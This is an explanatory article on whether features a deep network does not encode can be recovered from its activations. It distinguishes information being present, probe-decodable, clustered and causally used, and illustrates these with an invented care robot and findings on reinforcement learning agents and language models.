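# Can features that a deep network does not encode be recovered from its representations?

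## What does it mean for a network to encode a feature?

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as a choice of action, through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, which the next layer takes as its input. A layer's representation of an input to the network is the full list of activations it produces for that input. A layer with 256 units represents each image as a list of 256 numbers, or equivalently a point in 256-dimensional space.

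Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the weights, and the activations come without labels. To find out what a network has learned about its surroundings, researchers have to examine these weights and activations, and they have done so for decades. In 1991, for example, Elman applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, to the hidden states of a small network as it processed sentences word by word (mentioned in Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

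A feature here is a property of the input or the situation, such as where a person stands or how much they are moving. Barez and colleagues instead use the word for a structure inside the network that both predicts a concept and affects behaviour. Whether a network "encodes" a feature is not a single yes-or-no question, because people use "encodes" for at least four different claims, and a layer can satisfy one of them and fail another.

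### How a vision-based agent turns images into actions

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes the standard setup. At each step, the agent takes an action in its current state, moves to a new state and receives a reward, which is a single number. The goal of training is a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much total reward as possible. Often the agent gets only a partial observation of the state. A vision-based agent's observations are camera or screen images. Its first layers are usually convolutional, meaning that they slide small filters across the image and record how strongly each patch matches each filter.

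In an early example, *Robot gains Social Intelligence through Multimodal Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues, 2017) describes a humanoid Pepper robot placed in a cafeteria, a reception area and some common rooms to learn when to greet people. The robot could wait, look towards a person, wave or offer a handshake. For each decision, the network received the last eight grayscale frames and the last eight depth frames, less than a second of video at ten frames a second. It processed the two kinds of image in separate but identical streams, each ending in a layer of 256 units followed by four output numbers, one per action. Each output estimated a Q-value, which is the total future reward to expect after taking that action, with later rewards counting slightly less. The robot averaged the two streams' normalised outputs and took the action with the highest score, except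 when it was trying something at random.

A touch sensor in the hand supplied the reward: +1 for a handshake, −0.1 for an offered handshake that nobody took, 0 for the other three actions. The robot spent about four hours a day among people and then trained on its stored experience, adjusting the weights to shrink the squared error

(r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²

Here r is the reward that followed action a in situation s, s′ is the next situation, the maximum runs over the possible next actions a′, and γ = 0.99 is the discount on future reward. The estimate for an action should match the reward it brought plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. The difference between the two is the single error used to adjust the weights in every layer. After the network had trained for 14 days and 13,938 steps, three volunteers rated 95.3% of its choices right on scenes not used in training.

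The error term contains nothing about laptops, bags or what people are doing. Yet Qureshi and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to recognise the "activity in progress", because the robot waited in front of someone working on a laptop and someone whose hands were full. They based this conclusion on the robot's choices, not on the network's activations. A laptop-shaped patch in the image could have produced the same choice. Their experiment does show that reward shapes behaviour, since the robot always tried for a handshake when failure carried no penalty and was reluctant to try at all when the penalty was −1.

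Learning the visual layers and the policy together from reward has been standard practice since a network learned to play Atari games from screen images in 2015, according to *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning* (2020). *Loss is its own Reward* (2016) gives more direct evidence of what reward does to the layers. Researchers froze networks trained this way and tried to train decoders on the frozen layers for other prediction tasks. On most of those tasks, accuracy was more than 30% lower than for networks trained on them end to end, which suggests that the layers may have been narrowly fitted to the rewarded task.

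Two agents that solve the same task can organise their layers differently. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two networks with the same internal layers to solve a maze from the same top-down images. One used DQN, the method behind the greeting robot, which learns Q-values. The other used PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. Both succeeded, but the DQN network gave similar representations to positions that the maze's symmetry makes equivalent, while the PPO network gave similar representations to positions that call for the same move. A third algorithm, which learns values as DQN does but gathers its data as PPO does, produced representations like DQN's. This suggests that the learning objective was the main cause of the difference.

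### A care robot with a gap in its plot

In this invented example, a care robot works in the home of an older person. It has a camera and three actions: approach, speak and wait. Its network learned from reward, much as the greeting robot's did. An engineer records the last hidden layer's representations of a few thousand images and plots them as a projection, a two-dimensional picture of those high-dimensional points. When the engineer colours the points by the person's position, they form three distinct clusters, for bed, armchair and doorway. A cluster is a group of inputs whose representations lie closer to one another than to the rest. When the engineer instead colours the points by how active the person is, the colours look randomly mixed.

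"How active" could refer to activity level or agitation. Activity level is how much a person moves over a stated period, such as the last ten seconds, and a motion sensor can measure it. Agitation is a restless or distressed state, which is harder to measure because an observer can't see the distress and has to infer it. *Agitation in cognitive disorders* (Cummings, Mintzer and colleagues, 2014) sets out the International Psychogeriatric Association's definition for people with cognitive impairment. It requires behaviour consistent with emotional distress, together with excessive movement, verbal aggression or physical aggression. The behaviour must also persist or recur for at least two weeks and cause disability beyond what the cognitive impairment explains.

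A user exercising in front of the television has a high activity level but is calm, while a user who sits still and screams may be agitated. Activity and agitation do overlap in practice. Studies of wrist sensors in dementia take their agitation labels from human raters, who often use the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory, a 29-item questionnaire, as *Wrist accelerometry for monitoring dementia agitation behaviour in clinical settings* describes. According to the review *Noninvasive monitoring technologies to identify discomfort and distressing symptoms*, measured movement correlates with scores on that questionnaire, but with a second rating scale only in some studies. People also miss agitation. In *Agitation*, Ismail (2025) estimates that it affects up to 60% of people with Alzheimer's disease and calls its detection unreliable and often late. For the robot, agitation is a hidden variable,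 a property of the situation that it isn't told and could only infer from the camera's input.

### Four senses of "encodes"

If the engineer now reports that the layer "does not encode activity level", the report could deny any of these:

| Sense | What has to be true | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | The activations depend statistically on activity level | No direct test, though any successful readout proves it |
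| A stated kind of probe can read it | Some model of that kind predicts activity level from the activations better than a stated baseline | Train a probe |
| It forms clusters | Users with similar activity levels get representations that lie close together and apart from the rest | Compare distances; a plot gives a rough view |
| The actions depend on it | Changing activity level, and nothing else, changes what the robot does | Intervene |

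The weakest claim is that a feature is present in the representation. In *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, Su and Zhang (2026) count a property M as encoded in the representation φ(O) of an observation O when the mutual information I(φ(O); M) exceeds some threshold δ > 0. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. The definition involves no decoder, which makes it clean but very permissive. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) observe in *Use and usability* that, on this view, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are.

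Su and Zhang construct a small case in which the information is present and no readout can recover M. Let M follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the layer keep only M². The layer clearly carries information, since it fixes the size of M. But M and −M give the same activation, so any readout R must give them the same answer. Its average product with M is then zero, and the expected squared error comes to

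E[(R − M)²] = E[R²] + E[M²] ≥ 1

Always guessing the average, without using the layer, gives an error of 1. The care robot's equivalent would be a layer that kept how far the user's activity is from normal but lost whether it was above or below.

No readout works in that case, but more commonly one kind works and another doesn't. A probe is a small model trained to predict a feature from frozen activations, and a linear probe can use only a weighted sum of them. Calling a feature "decodable" therefore means little without specifying the kind of probe and the score it has to beat. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) reports an example from networks that simulate Atari games. At one decoder layer, a small nonlinear network predicted the ball's position with an R² of 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A linear probe at the same layer scored −0.27. In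 a biological example that Baker and colleagues call a classic, the signal leaving the retina contains the identity of the object in view, but extracting that identity takes a good deal of further processing.

A feature can also be easy to read without forming clusters. Suppose the care robot's layer had two activations. The first is 0, 10 or 20 for bed, armchair or doorway, and the second rises smoothly from 0 to 1 with activity level. A linear probe can read activity level perfectly from the second activation. But the points for two users in the same place are at most 1 apart, and the points for two users in different places are at least 10 apart, so the points form three clusters for position and none for activity level.

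*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a trained network much like this. It learned to output two features of its input, one easy (a linear function of the input) and one hard (a highly nonlinear function), and got both right on all the held-out test data. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. As in the care robot's plot, the top principal components showed clear clusters for the easy feature and no clear trace of the hard one. Yet the network computed both outputs from that layer with a linear classifier, so the hard feature could be read out linearly.

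Clusters need not affect behaviour. In another of Su and Zhang's constructions, the layer holds two independent numbers, M and Z, and the output depends only on the sign of Z. If M takes two widely separated values, the layer's activations form two clean clusters, but the difference between them has no effect on the output. The care robot's images might split this way into daylight and lamplight, with the same choice of actions in both.

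In the remaining sense, a network encodes a feature if its actions depend on that feature. Su and Zhang define this dependence by intervention. A network f uses M if P(f(O) | do(M = m₁)) differs from P(f(O) | do(M = m₂)) for some pair of values m₁ and m₂, where "do" means that an experimenter sets M instead of waiting for it to vary. For the greeting robot, intervening would have meant showing it the same person at the same desk with the same laptop, once typing and once idle.

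Researchers can intervene inside the network as well. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, did this with current camera-driven robot policies, which learn from demonstrations rather than reward. They recorded a policy's activations during one task, then used them to replace its activations in a different scene with a different instruction. On a physical arm, the replacement produced the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. Random changes of the same size did so in 1 of 48 trials.

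The same policies show that a network may barely use information that a probe can read from it. In every language-capable model that Grant and colleagues tested, a linear probe identified the kind of instruction the robot had received with over 99% accuracy. Yet on tasks where the scene revealed the goal, one of those models, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded in 96% of episodes with an empty instruction, against 100% with the correct one. On tasks where the scene didn't reveal the goal, an empty instruction cut its success from 98% to 12%. Whether a network uses such information can therefore depend on the task as well as on the network.

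Readable but unused features can be common. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) covers 945 combinations of feature, task and model, in networks that process electrical recordings of the brain. The researchers erased each encoded feature from the activations and measured how much task performance fell. By their criteria, 68.6% of the combinations were encoded and used, 21.1% were encoded but not used, and 10.4% were not encoded. We have no reason to expect the same proportions in a robot.

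The four senses cannot be ranked so that each implies the ones below it. In the network that Lampinen and colleagues describe, the hard feature was in use without forming clusters. But one implication does hold. If changing only the user's activity level changes the robot's action, and the chosen layer is the only route from camera to action, then that layer must carry information about activity level in some format.

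The care robot's engineer has only a plot, which can show clusters in the layer's activations, but only as far as two dimensions preserve the distances between them. The user's activity level may still be in the layer, where some probe could read it, and it may already affect whether the robot speaks or waits. Or it may be missing from the layer. How can the engineer tell which is true, and if it is missing, can anyone still recover the user's activity level from the activations?

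## Can anything be recovered from a representation that does not encode it?

The answer depends on which of the four claims the engineer is denying. The earlier examples showed that a probe may still read a feature that forms no clusters or has no effect on the actions, and that a nonlinear probe may succeed where a linear one fails. Recovery is impossible only when the information is absent from the layer, and a theorem proves that case.

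### Why no reader can add information

Write Y for the feature, X for the camera images and Z for the layer's activations. The mutual information between the feature and the layer is

I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

H(Y) is the entropy of Y, −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), which measures in bits how uncertain Y is before the layer's representation Z is known. H(Y|Z) is the average uncertainty that remains once Z is known. Suppose the person is agitated in 30% of an invented set of the care robot's clips. Then H(Y) is 0.88 bits, and a layer that determined whether the person was agitated in every clip would carry all 0.88 bits.

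The data processing inequality limits what any computation can do with this quantity. If the network computes Z from X alone, then

I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;X)

The proof is short. The information that X and Z jointly carry about Y splits up in two ways:

I(Y;X) + I(Y;Z|X) = I(Y;Z) + I(Y;X|Z)

Someone who already has the images learns nothing more from activations that the network computed from them, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right can't be negative, and the inequality follows. The word "alone" matters because if the robot also has a memory or a clock, X has to include the earlier images or the clock reading.

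The same argument applies to anything computed from Z, so the output R of any probe, however large, satisfies I(Y;R) ≤ I(Y;Z). If I(Y;Z) is zero, the chance of agitation is 30% whatever the activations are. The most accurate strategy for a probe is then to answer "calm" every time, which is right about 70% of the time and doesn't require the layer.

### Readers that supply the answer themselves

A reader can still produce a detailed and convincing answer, because it may bring a lot of its own knowledge. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024), Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues examined methods that use an image generator to reconstruct what a person was looking at from brain scans. They broke the link between scans and pictures by shuffling the values at each point of the brain across the test set. They then fed the shuffled data to one of the methods, generated five images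 for each target and kept the best one, as that method's original study had done. The results still looked convincing. The generator made the images realistic, and much of their resemblance to the targets came from choosing the best image, which requires comparing the images with the true picture.

*Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures from brain activity, describes how, as the output depends less on the brain signal, it approaches the generator's typical picture for the inferred category. The output stays just as fluent, so its fluency is not evidence that the imagined picture has been recovered.

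Methods that use one language model to describe another's activations in words have the same problem. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested these methods on questions like which currency a country has. With Llama 3 in both roles, the better of two methods averaged 64% correct, and the same model also averaged 64% when given only the input text. With Ministral, the averages were 61% with activations and 68% with only the text. A correct answer to these questions is therefore weak evidence of what the target model had worked out, though the activations did carry much of the input text.

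If the care robot's engineer asked such a reader about one evening clip, it might answer that the person seems restless. The answer could be true without being based on the clip at all, if the reader had learned elsewhere that people with dementia are often restless in the evening. The obvious control is to give the reader activations from the wrong clips and see whether its answers get worse.

### Other places where the information may survive

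The inequality compares a layer with what came before it, so information that the last hidden layer lacks may still be in an earlier one. *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) gives the general rule that when each layer takes its input only from the layer before, any feature decodable at a later layer is also decodable at an earlier one, so a feature missing from an early layer is missing from all later ones. The rule does not hold if a connection bypasses the early layer or if a memory brings in older frames.

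Another time step may help too. Suppose a layer records only whether the person's hand is to the left (−1) or the right (+1) of the body, and that in each frame the two are equally likely, whatever came before. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be the codes for two successive frames, and let Y be whether the hand changed sides. Neither code alone gives any hint of Y. Together they settle it, because the hand changed sides exactly when the codes differ:

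I(Y;Z₁) = 0, I(Y;Z₂) = 0, I(Y;Z₁,Z₂) = 1 bit

This doesn't violate the inequality, since the pair is a different variable from either of its members. The care robot may well be an example. Its plot has clusters for bed, armchair and doorway, so a series of its representations would reveal someone pacing between the armchair and the doorway, even if no single representation did, but would not reveal someone fidgeting in the armchair.

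Finally, an engineer can go back to the input, label it and train a separate model on it, but only if they kept the footage and not just the activations. Even the footage won't help if a person's distress was audible but not visible, because a robot with only a camera never captured that information.

### Recovery through a correlate

Exact independence is probably rare in a trained layer, because the features of a scene tend to be correlated. In the invented case, suppose that a third of the clips come from the evening. The person is agitated in 60% of those and in 15% of the daytime clips, which gives 30% overall. Suppose also that the layer encodes the time of day, perhaps through the brightness of the window, but nothing about the person.

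| Clips | Share of all clips | Agitated | Best guess from the layer | Accuracy | Accuracy of one fixed guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | 33.3% | 60% | agitated | 60% | 60% |
| Day | 66.7% | 15% | calm | 85% | 85% |
| All | 100% | 30% | depends on the time | 76.7% | 70% |

A probe on this layer would be right 76.7% of the time (a third of 60% plus two thirds of 85%), against a baseline of 70%. The layer carries 0.15 of the 0.88 bits. It "encodes" agitation in the weakest sense of the word, and anyone who reported the probe's score without further checks would say the network had learned to detect agitation.

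The check is to score the probe separately on evening and daytime clips. On evening clips, the probe always predicts "agitated" and is right 60% of the time, the same as a fixed guess. It does no better than a fixed guess on daytime clips either, so its whole advantage came from telling evening from day. With C as the time of day, the check tests whether I(Y;Z|C) is above zero, and here it is exactly zero.

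In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) estimated a quantity of this kind for BERT, a language model that represents each word in its context. They measured how much its representations reveal about a word's part of speech beyond what the word itself reveals. They call this difference the gain and prove that it equals the mutual information conditional on the control. Most of the information a probe could extract about parts of speech came with the identity of the word. Compared with standard word vectors that ignore context, BERT showed a positive gain in only five of eleven languages, and the gain was always less than 9% of the total uncertainty. In English it was 0.16 of 3.61 bits.

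Some of their estimates were negative, although the true gain can't be. They attribute this to the difficulty of training good enough probes on limited data. A within-group comparison on a few hundred clips could be too high or too low for the same reason.

Recovery through a correlate can still be useful. If the robot only needs to speak more softly when agitation is likely, 76.7% accuracy is better than 70%. But the rule depends on the correlation holding. In a second home where the rates are reversed, with agitation in 60% of daytime clips and 15% of evening ones, the same rule would be right only 31.7% of the time, while always answering "calm" would be right 55% of the time.

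The check also covers only the correlates that someone thought to test. A probe that keeps its advantage within each time of day might still be relying on which room the person is in. Grouping can also remove too much. If the engineer compared only clips with the same amount of movement, most of the visible signs of agitation would disappear along with the correlate.

### Why "present" is weaker than it sounds

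The layers discussed so far carry too little information, but a layer can also lose nothing and still be unusable. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt them, but they are nearly useless to anyone without the key or that much computing power.

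Encryption is a one-to-one map: different messages always give different ciphertexts, so the map has an inverse. For any such map f, applying the data processing inequality twice gives

I(Y;X) ≥ I(Y;f(X)) ≥ I(Y;f⁻¹(f(X))) = I(Y;X)

The first and last terms are the same, so all the terms between them are equal too. Pimentel and colleagues apply this to BERT. If every sentence gets its own representation, which they consider a mild assumption, then the representations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences do. This follows without an experiment, and it would be equally true of a network that had learned no grammar.

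Any trained probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a higher one. Pimentel and colleagues therefore argue that researchers who want to estimate mutual information should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. But a perfect probe would then reveal facts about language and none about the network. They conclude that the field should study how easy a feature is to extract, though they don't offer a way to measure this.

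Neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina". A decoder that names objects from the retina's signal doesn't show that the retina recognises them. Ivanova and colleagues raise the same objection to unrestricted probes of artificial networks. If everything such a probe could decode counted as encoded, the care robot's raw camera image would already encode everything the camera captures, including activity level, before the network processes it.

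Intervening on a network's activations doesn't automatically avoid this problem. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied tests in which researchers match a network's activations to the variables of an algorithm, swap activations between inputs, and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They proved that if the matching can be arbitrarily complex, any network can be matched to any algorithm, under assumptions they regard as reasonable. On a task about sentence grammar, language models with random weights passed the test 100% of the time. Intervening on the scene itself, such as by filming the same person still and then moving, needs no such matching and doesn't have this weakness.

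Xu and colleagues' own remedy is to define information relative to a class of readers. Let V be the class, for instance all linear probes, and let f[z](y) be the probability that a reader f assigns to the true value y after seeing z. Then

H_V(Y|Z) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[z](y) that any f in V can reach

I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z)

where H_V(Y) is the same quantity for readers that see nothing. If V contains every possible reader, I_V is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear readers that assume normally distributed errors of a fixed size, I_V is the familiar R² multiplied by the variance of Y. And if Z and Y are independent, I_V is zero for every class, so the impossibility result survives.

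The data processing inequality does not hold for the information that a linear probe can use, as the moving hand example shows. Whether the hand changed sides is uncorrelated with Z₁ and with Z₂, so the best linear probe on the two always predicts the average and gets an R² of 0. If the next layer computes the activations max(0, Z₁ + Z₂) and max(0, −Z₁ − Z₂), their sum is 2 when the hand stayed where it was and 0 when it changed sides, so a linear probe on that layer predicts the movement perfectly. The total information about the movement is 1 bit both before and after this layer, but a linear probe can use none of it before and all of it after.

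Computation can therefore create usable information, as decryption does. Ivanova and colleagues' rule about earlier layers needs qualifying for the same reason. Some probe can always recover from the earlier layer what a given probe recovers from the later one, but it may have to be much more powerful. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) develops the same idea for whole datasets. A strong pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret seed into a long string of digits. In the paper's account, those digits are effectively random to any observer with limited computing time and no seed.

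For the care robot, this changes the question from whether the representation contains activity level to which decoders could recover it. The most relevant decoder might be the robot's own next layer, a linear probe, or the best model the engineer can train, and the right capacity for the probe depends on which of these the engineer has in mind.

### Networks that lose nothing

BERT's one-to-one property was an assumption in 2020. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved the property for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most chatbots. An injective map never sends two different inputs to the same output. A decoder-only transformer reads a text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of activations at each position. Their theorem is that, with probability one, no two different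 texts produce the same activations at the last position.

In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between any two texts' final activations as a function of the model's weights. Because the model's components are real-analytic (smooth in a strong sense), this function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. They rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that separate the two texts. Random starting weights therefore have probability zero of giving both texts the same final activations. A step of gradient descent can't map a region of weights with volume to a set without any, so training doesn't create collisions either.

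They also searched for collisions in six models, comparing about 5 billion pairs of texts, and found none. Their inversion algorithm works through a text one position at a time, trying candidate tokens until one reproduces the recorded activations. On GPT-2 Small, it exactly recovered all 100 test texts, each 20 tokens long, in 28 seconds on average. But it needs the activations at every position, and recovering a text efficiently from the last position alone remains unsolved.

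*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) shows how hard recovering information a representation does not encode is. Badger froze small language models and trained decoders, usually as large as the models themselves, to reconstruct inputs of up to 512 tokens from the final activations at the last position. The decoders got about 5% of the tokens right, compared with 4.7% for models with random weights. When the frozen model had instead learned to reproduce its input, they got 77% right for one architecture and 34% for another.

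Badger concludes that language models store little of their input. If the theorem holds for these models, that can't be true in terms of mutual information, but it fairly describes how much of the input a decoder of that size could use. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) broadens what counts as "present" even further, sketching a proof that even a model's next-token probabilities are unique to the text that produced them.

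None of this applies directly to a camera-driven robot. The theorem covers a finite set of texts and smooth components, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision transformers as an open problem. Many vision networks fall outside the proof because they replace negative values with zero, which turns −1 and −3 into the same number. Many also pool, keeping only the largest or the average value from each small area. Even a vision transformer, which computes a separate vector for each image patch, passes only one summary vector to its classification layers, as *Inverting Neural Networks* (2026) notes.

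Rounding can cause collisions, where different inputs get the same representation. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025), language models showed no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. Some vision systems round much more coarsely, by replacing each image patch with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. *Mutual Enhancement Between Global Tokens and Patch Tokens* (2026) derives a minimum reconstruction error above zero for these systems. The lost information includes fine detail and exact shades of grey.

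A small robot network must give some different images the same representation. A greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels with 256 shades takes 56,448 bits to specify, but a layer of 256 activations at 32 bits each can hold only 8,192. Nearly all possible images are meaningless static, though, so this doesn't prove that any two real scenes share a representation.

A collision also matters only if the merged images differ in the feature. A person who moves from the bed to the doorway changes a large part of the picture, while someone plucking at a sleeve changes a few pixels, which pooling and rounding are much more likely to erase. No theorem or counting argument establishes whether the care robot's last layer preserves such a small movement.

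## Why would an agent that sees a person fail to represent how active the person is?

The cause may lie in the camera feed or in the training. A layer can't carry more information about activity level than the frames it receives, so it makes sense to consider the frames first.

### How much movement a few frames can show

A single frame shows posture but not movement. A raised arm looks the same whether the person is waving it or resting it on a shelf. Designers of vision-based agents usually deal with this by frame stacking, giving the network several recent frames at once. The Atari-playing agents in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026), for example, receive four greyscale frames. Atari games run at 60 frames a second and agents typically see every fourth frame, so the frames they receive are 1/15 of a second apart. Four of them span 0.2 seconds, which is long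 enough to show which way a ball is flying.

It is too short for pacing or rocking, which repeat over seconds. Suppose a person in the armchair rocks 10 cm to either side of upright, once every two seconds, so that their position in centimetres at time t is

x(t) = 10 · sin(πt)

A 0.2-second window centred on the middle of a rocking person's swing shows 6.2 cm of movement. A window centred on the end of a swing shows less than half a centimetre, so the same person seems to be sitting still. A calm person who leans over once to pick up a cup may look just like the rocking person in mid-swing.

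Short windows carry some information, because an active person is more likely than a calm one to be moving during them. Suppose that active people move 60% of the time and calm people 10%, that the two are equally common, and that a window reveals only whether the person is moving. The best rule is to answer "active" when there is movement and "calm" otherwise, which is right for 60% of the active people and 90% of the calm ones, or 75% overall. No probe on any layer could do better, however the engineer trained the network. The greeting robot's eight frames spanned 0.7 seconds, only about a third of one rocking cycle.

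### When the reward makes two states equivalent

Even if the frames show enough movement, reward may give the network nothing to gain from representing it. Bisimulation makes this precise. A grouping of states is a bisimulation if any two states s and s′ in the same group satisfy two conditions:

R(s, a) = R(s′, a) for every action a

P(G | s, a) = P(G | s′, a) for every action a and every group G

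Here R is the reward, and P(G | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to a state in group G. So equivalent states bring the same rewards and lead to equivalent states.

Suppose the care robot's reward depends only on its action and on where the person is, and that the person's activity level doesn't affect where they go next. If states are grouped by place alone, a calm person and an active person in the armchair bring the same reward for each action and have the same chances of being in the bed, armchair or doorway group at the next step. The active person will probably still be active then, but this doesn't change those chances, because each group contains both calm and active people. An ideal encoder of this kind, with one representation per group, therefore gives both people the same representation, which carries no information about activity level beyond what the person's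 place implies.

In practice, features often matter a little. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, use a graded version called the bisimulation metric:

d(s, s′) = max over a of [(1 − c) · |R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + c · W(P(· | s, a), P(· | s′, a))]

The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the future. W is the "earth mover" distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution over next states into the other, where the work of moving probability is the amount moved times the distance d it travels.

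In an invented two-step episode with c = 0.9, approaching the person at the last step earns 1 if the person is in the doorway and 0 if the person is in the armchair, so these states are (1 − 0.9) × 1 = 0.1 apart. At the first step the person is in the armchair and no action earns anything, but an active person has a 40% chance of going to the doorway and a calm person has a 10% chance. The earth mover distance between their next-state distributions is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, so the calm and active states are 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.027 apart. An encoder that reproduced these distances would represent activity level, but only about a quarter as strongly as place.

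Zhang and colleagues trained encoders on pairs of images so that the distance between two representations approached the difference in reward plus the discounted distance between the predicted next representations. In a driving simulator, their agent covered an average of 179 metres, compared with 123 for an agent that learned directly from the images. Its encoder gave similar representations to scenes with an obstacle on the right, whether that was a dark wall, a bright car or a truck. The researchers also proved that such a representation keeps everything that causally affects the reward, so it can be used for any new reward that depends only on those causes. An encoder trained for walking worked for running, but they expect it wouldn't work for picking up objects, which it would have learned to ignore. A care robot trained only to hand over a cup could likewise have learned to ignore a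 person's restlessness, which would be a problem if someone later asked it to respond to that.

The definition above compares states under every action, whereas Zhang and colleagues' training compares them only under the actions the agent took. This could matter for the care robot. An agitated person may react badly when the robot speaks, but if the robot never speaks to people in the armchair, its experience will include the same rewards for agitated and calm people there.

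Bisimulation describes the most that reward could justify discarding, but a typical network doesn't discard that much, because ordinary reward training includes no term that pulls equivalent states together. Some recent systems add such a term, including *JEPA-Bisim* (2026), which uses it to suppress irrelevant visual features in a network that predicts and plans. Even then, the network may not discard everything irrelevant. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) points out that Zhang and colleagues' method can capture irrelevant noise if the noise is correlated over time, because the method also learns to predict what comes next. Activity level is correlated over time too, so the network might encode it for the same reason.

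Some evidence suggests that ordinary training also organises layers around reward. In *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021) used PCA to plot the hidden-layer activations of a network controlling a camera-driven robot arm. States with similar rewards lay close together after training but not before. But the plots covered only three episodes, and the reward rose as the gripper approached the object, so the layer may have been organised by position instead.

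### Stronger signals in the same image

A network can also fail to encode a useful signal when another signal is larger or easier to encode. Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling*, studied networks that infer from unlabelled video what action took place between two frames. One existing method guides such a network with changes in the features of V-JEPA 2, a large pretrained video model. Xie and colleagues averaged those features over each frame, took the normalised difference between two frames, and trained a linear probe on it to predict the action of a simulated body. Natural video behind the body filled most of the image. The probe's R² was 0.00 or lower on all four tasks, whether the frames were one step or five steps apart.

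On real robot video, the same kind of probe predicted the movement of the arm's tip with an R² of 0.40, 0.71 and 0.24 on three datasets. So changes in these features can reveal movement when the background is less busy. V-JEPA 2 is not a reward-trained agent, and because the result comes from a linear probe on averaged features, it doesn't prove that the full features lacked the action. But it suggests that a television behind the care robot's user could be a problem.

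A smaller representation doesn't necessarily favour the body over the background. Xie and colleagues trained a compact representation to predict its own future, then used it to find the most similar image among scenes with different backgrounds. The pose in that image was among the closest 1% only 10% of the time, compared with 32% for the larger representation that the compact one replaced. They note that a representation of only the static background would predict its own future perfectly.

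The competing signal can be small if it makes the training task easy. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues, 2019) reports an example from the game Boxing, which shows a clock on screen. One encoder learned to pick out, from a set of frames, the one that came later in the same game, and reading the clock is nearly enough to do that. Linear probes on this encoder recovered the clock with an F1 score of 0.79 out of 1 (F1 penalises both misses and false alarms), but scored between 0.04 and 0.19 for the four coordinates of the two boxers. With an encoder trained to predict the next frame's pixels, the scores were 0.27 for the clock and 0.42 to 0.54 for the coordinates.

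A network can also rely more on an easy feature than on one that predicts the label better. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained small networks on strings of 32 bits in which two features predicted the label. The easy feature could be extracted with a weighted sum of bits. The hard one was an exclusive-or, which depends on whether bits differ, much as the moving hand's change of side depended on whether two codes differed. The networks relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time and the hard feature matched it 90% of the time. If the brightness of the window predicts the care robot's reward nearly as well as the person's movement does, the network may learn brightness instead.

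### Memory that keeps what the goal requires

A network with memory could add up movement over many seconds, but training also shapes what it remembers. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to reach a given point in unfamiliar simulated houses. The agents had no camera and sensed only their own position and heading. Their recurrent networks carried a list of numbers from one step to the next, and they were rewarded only for approaching and reaching the goal. The agents succeeded in 95% of episodes, and performance improved with longer memory, up to about 1,000 steps.

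The agents had no collision sensor and no collision labels, yet a linear probe could tell from their memory whether the last action had caused a collision, with 98% accuracy against 50% for guessing. Knowing about collisions helps a blind agent follow walls, so reward alone was enough to produce that representation.

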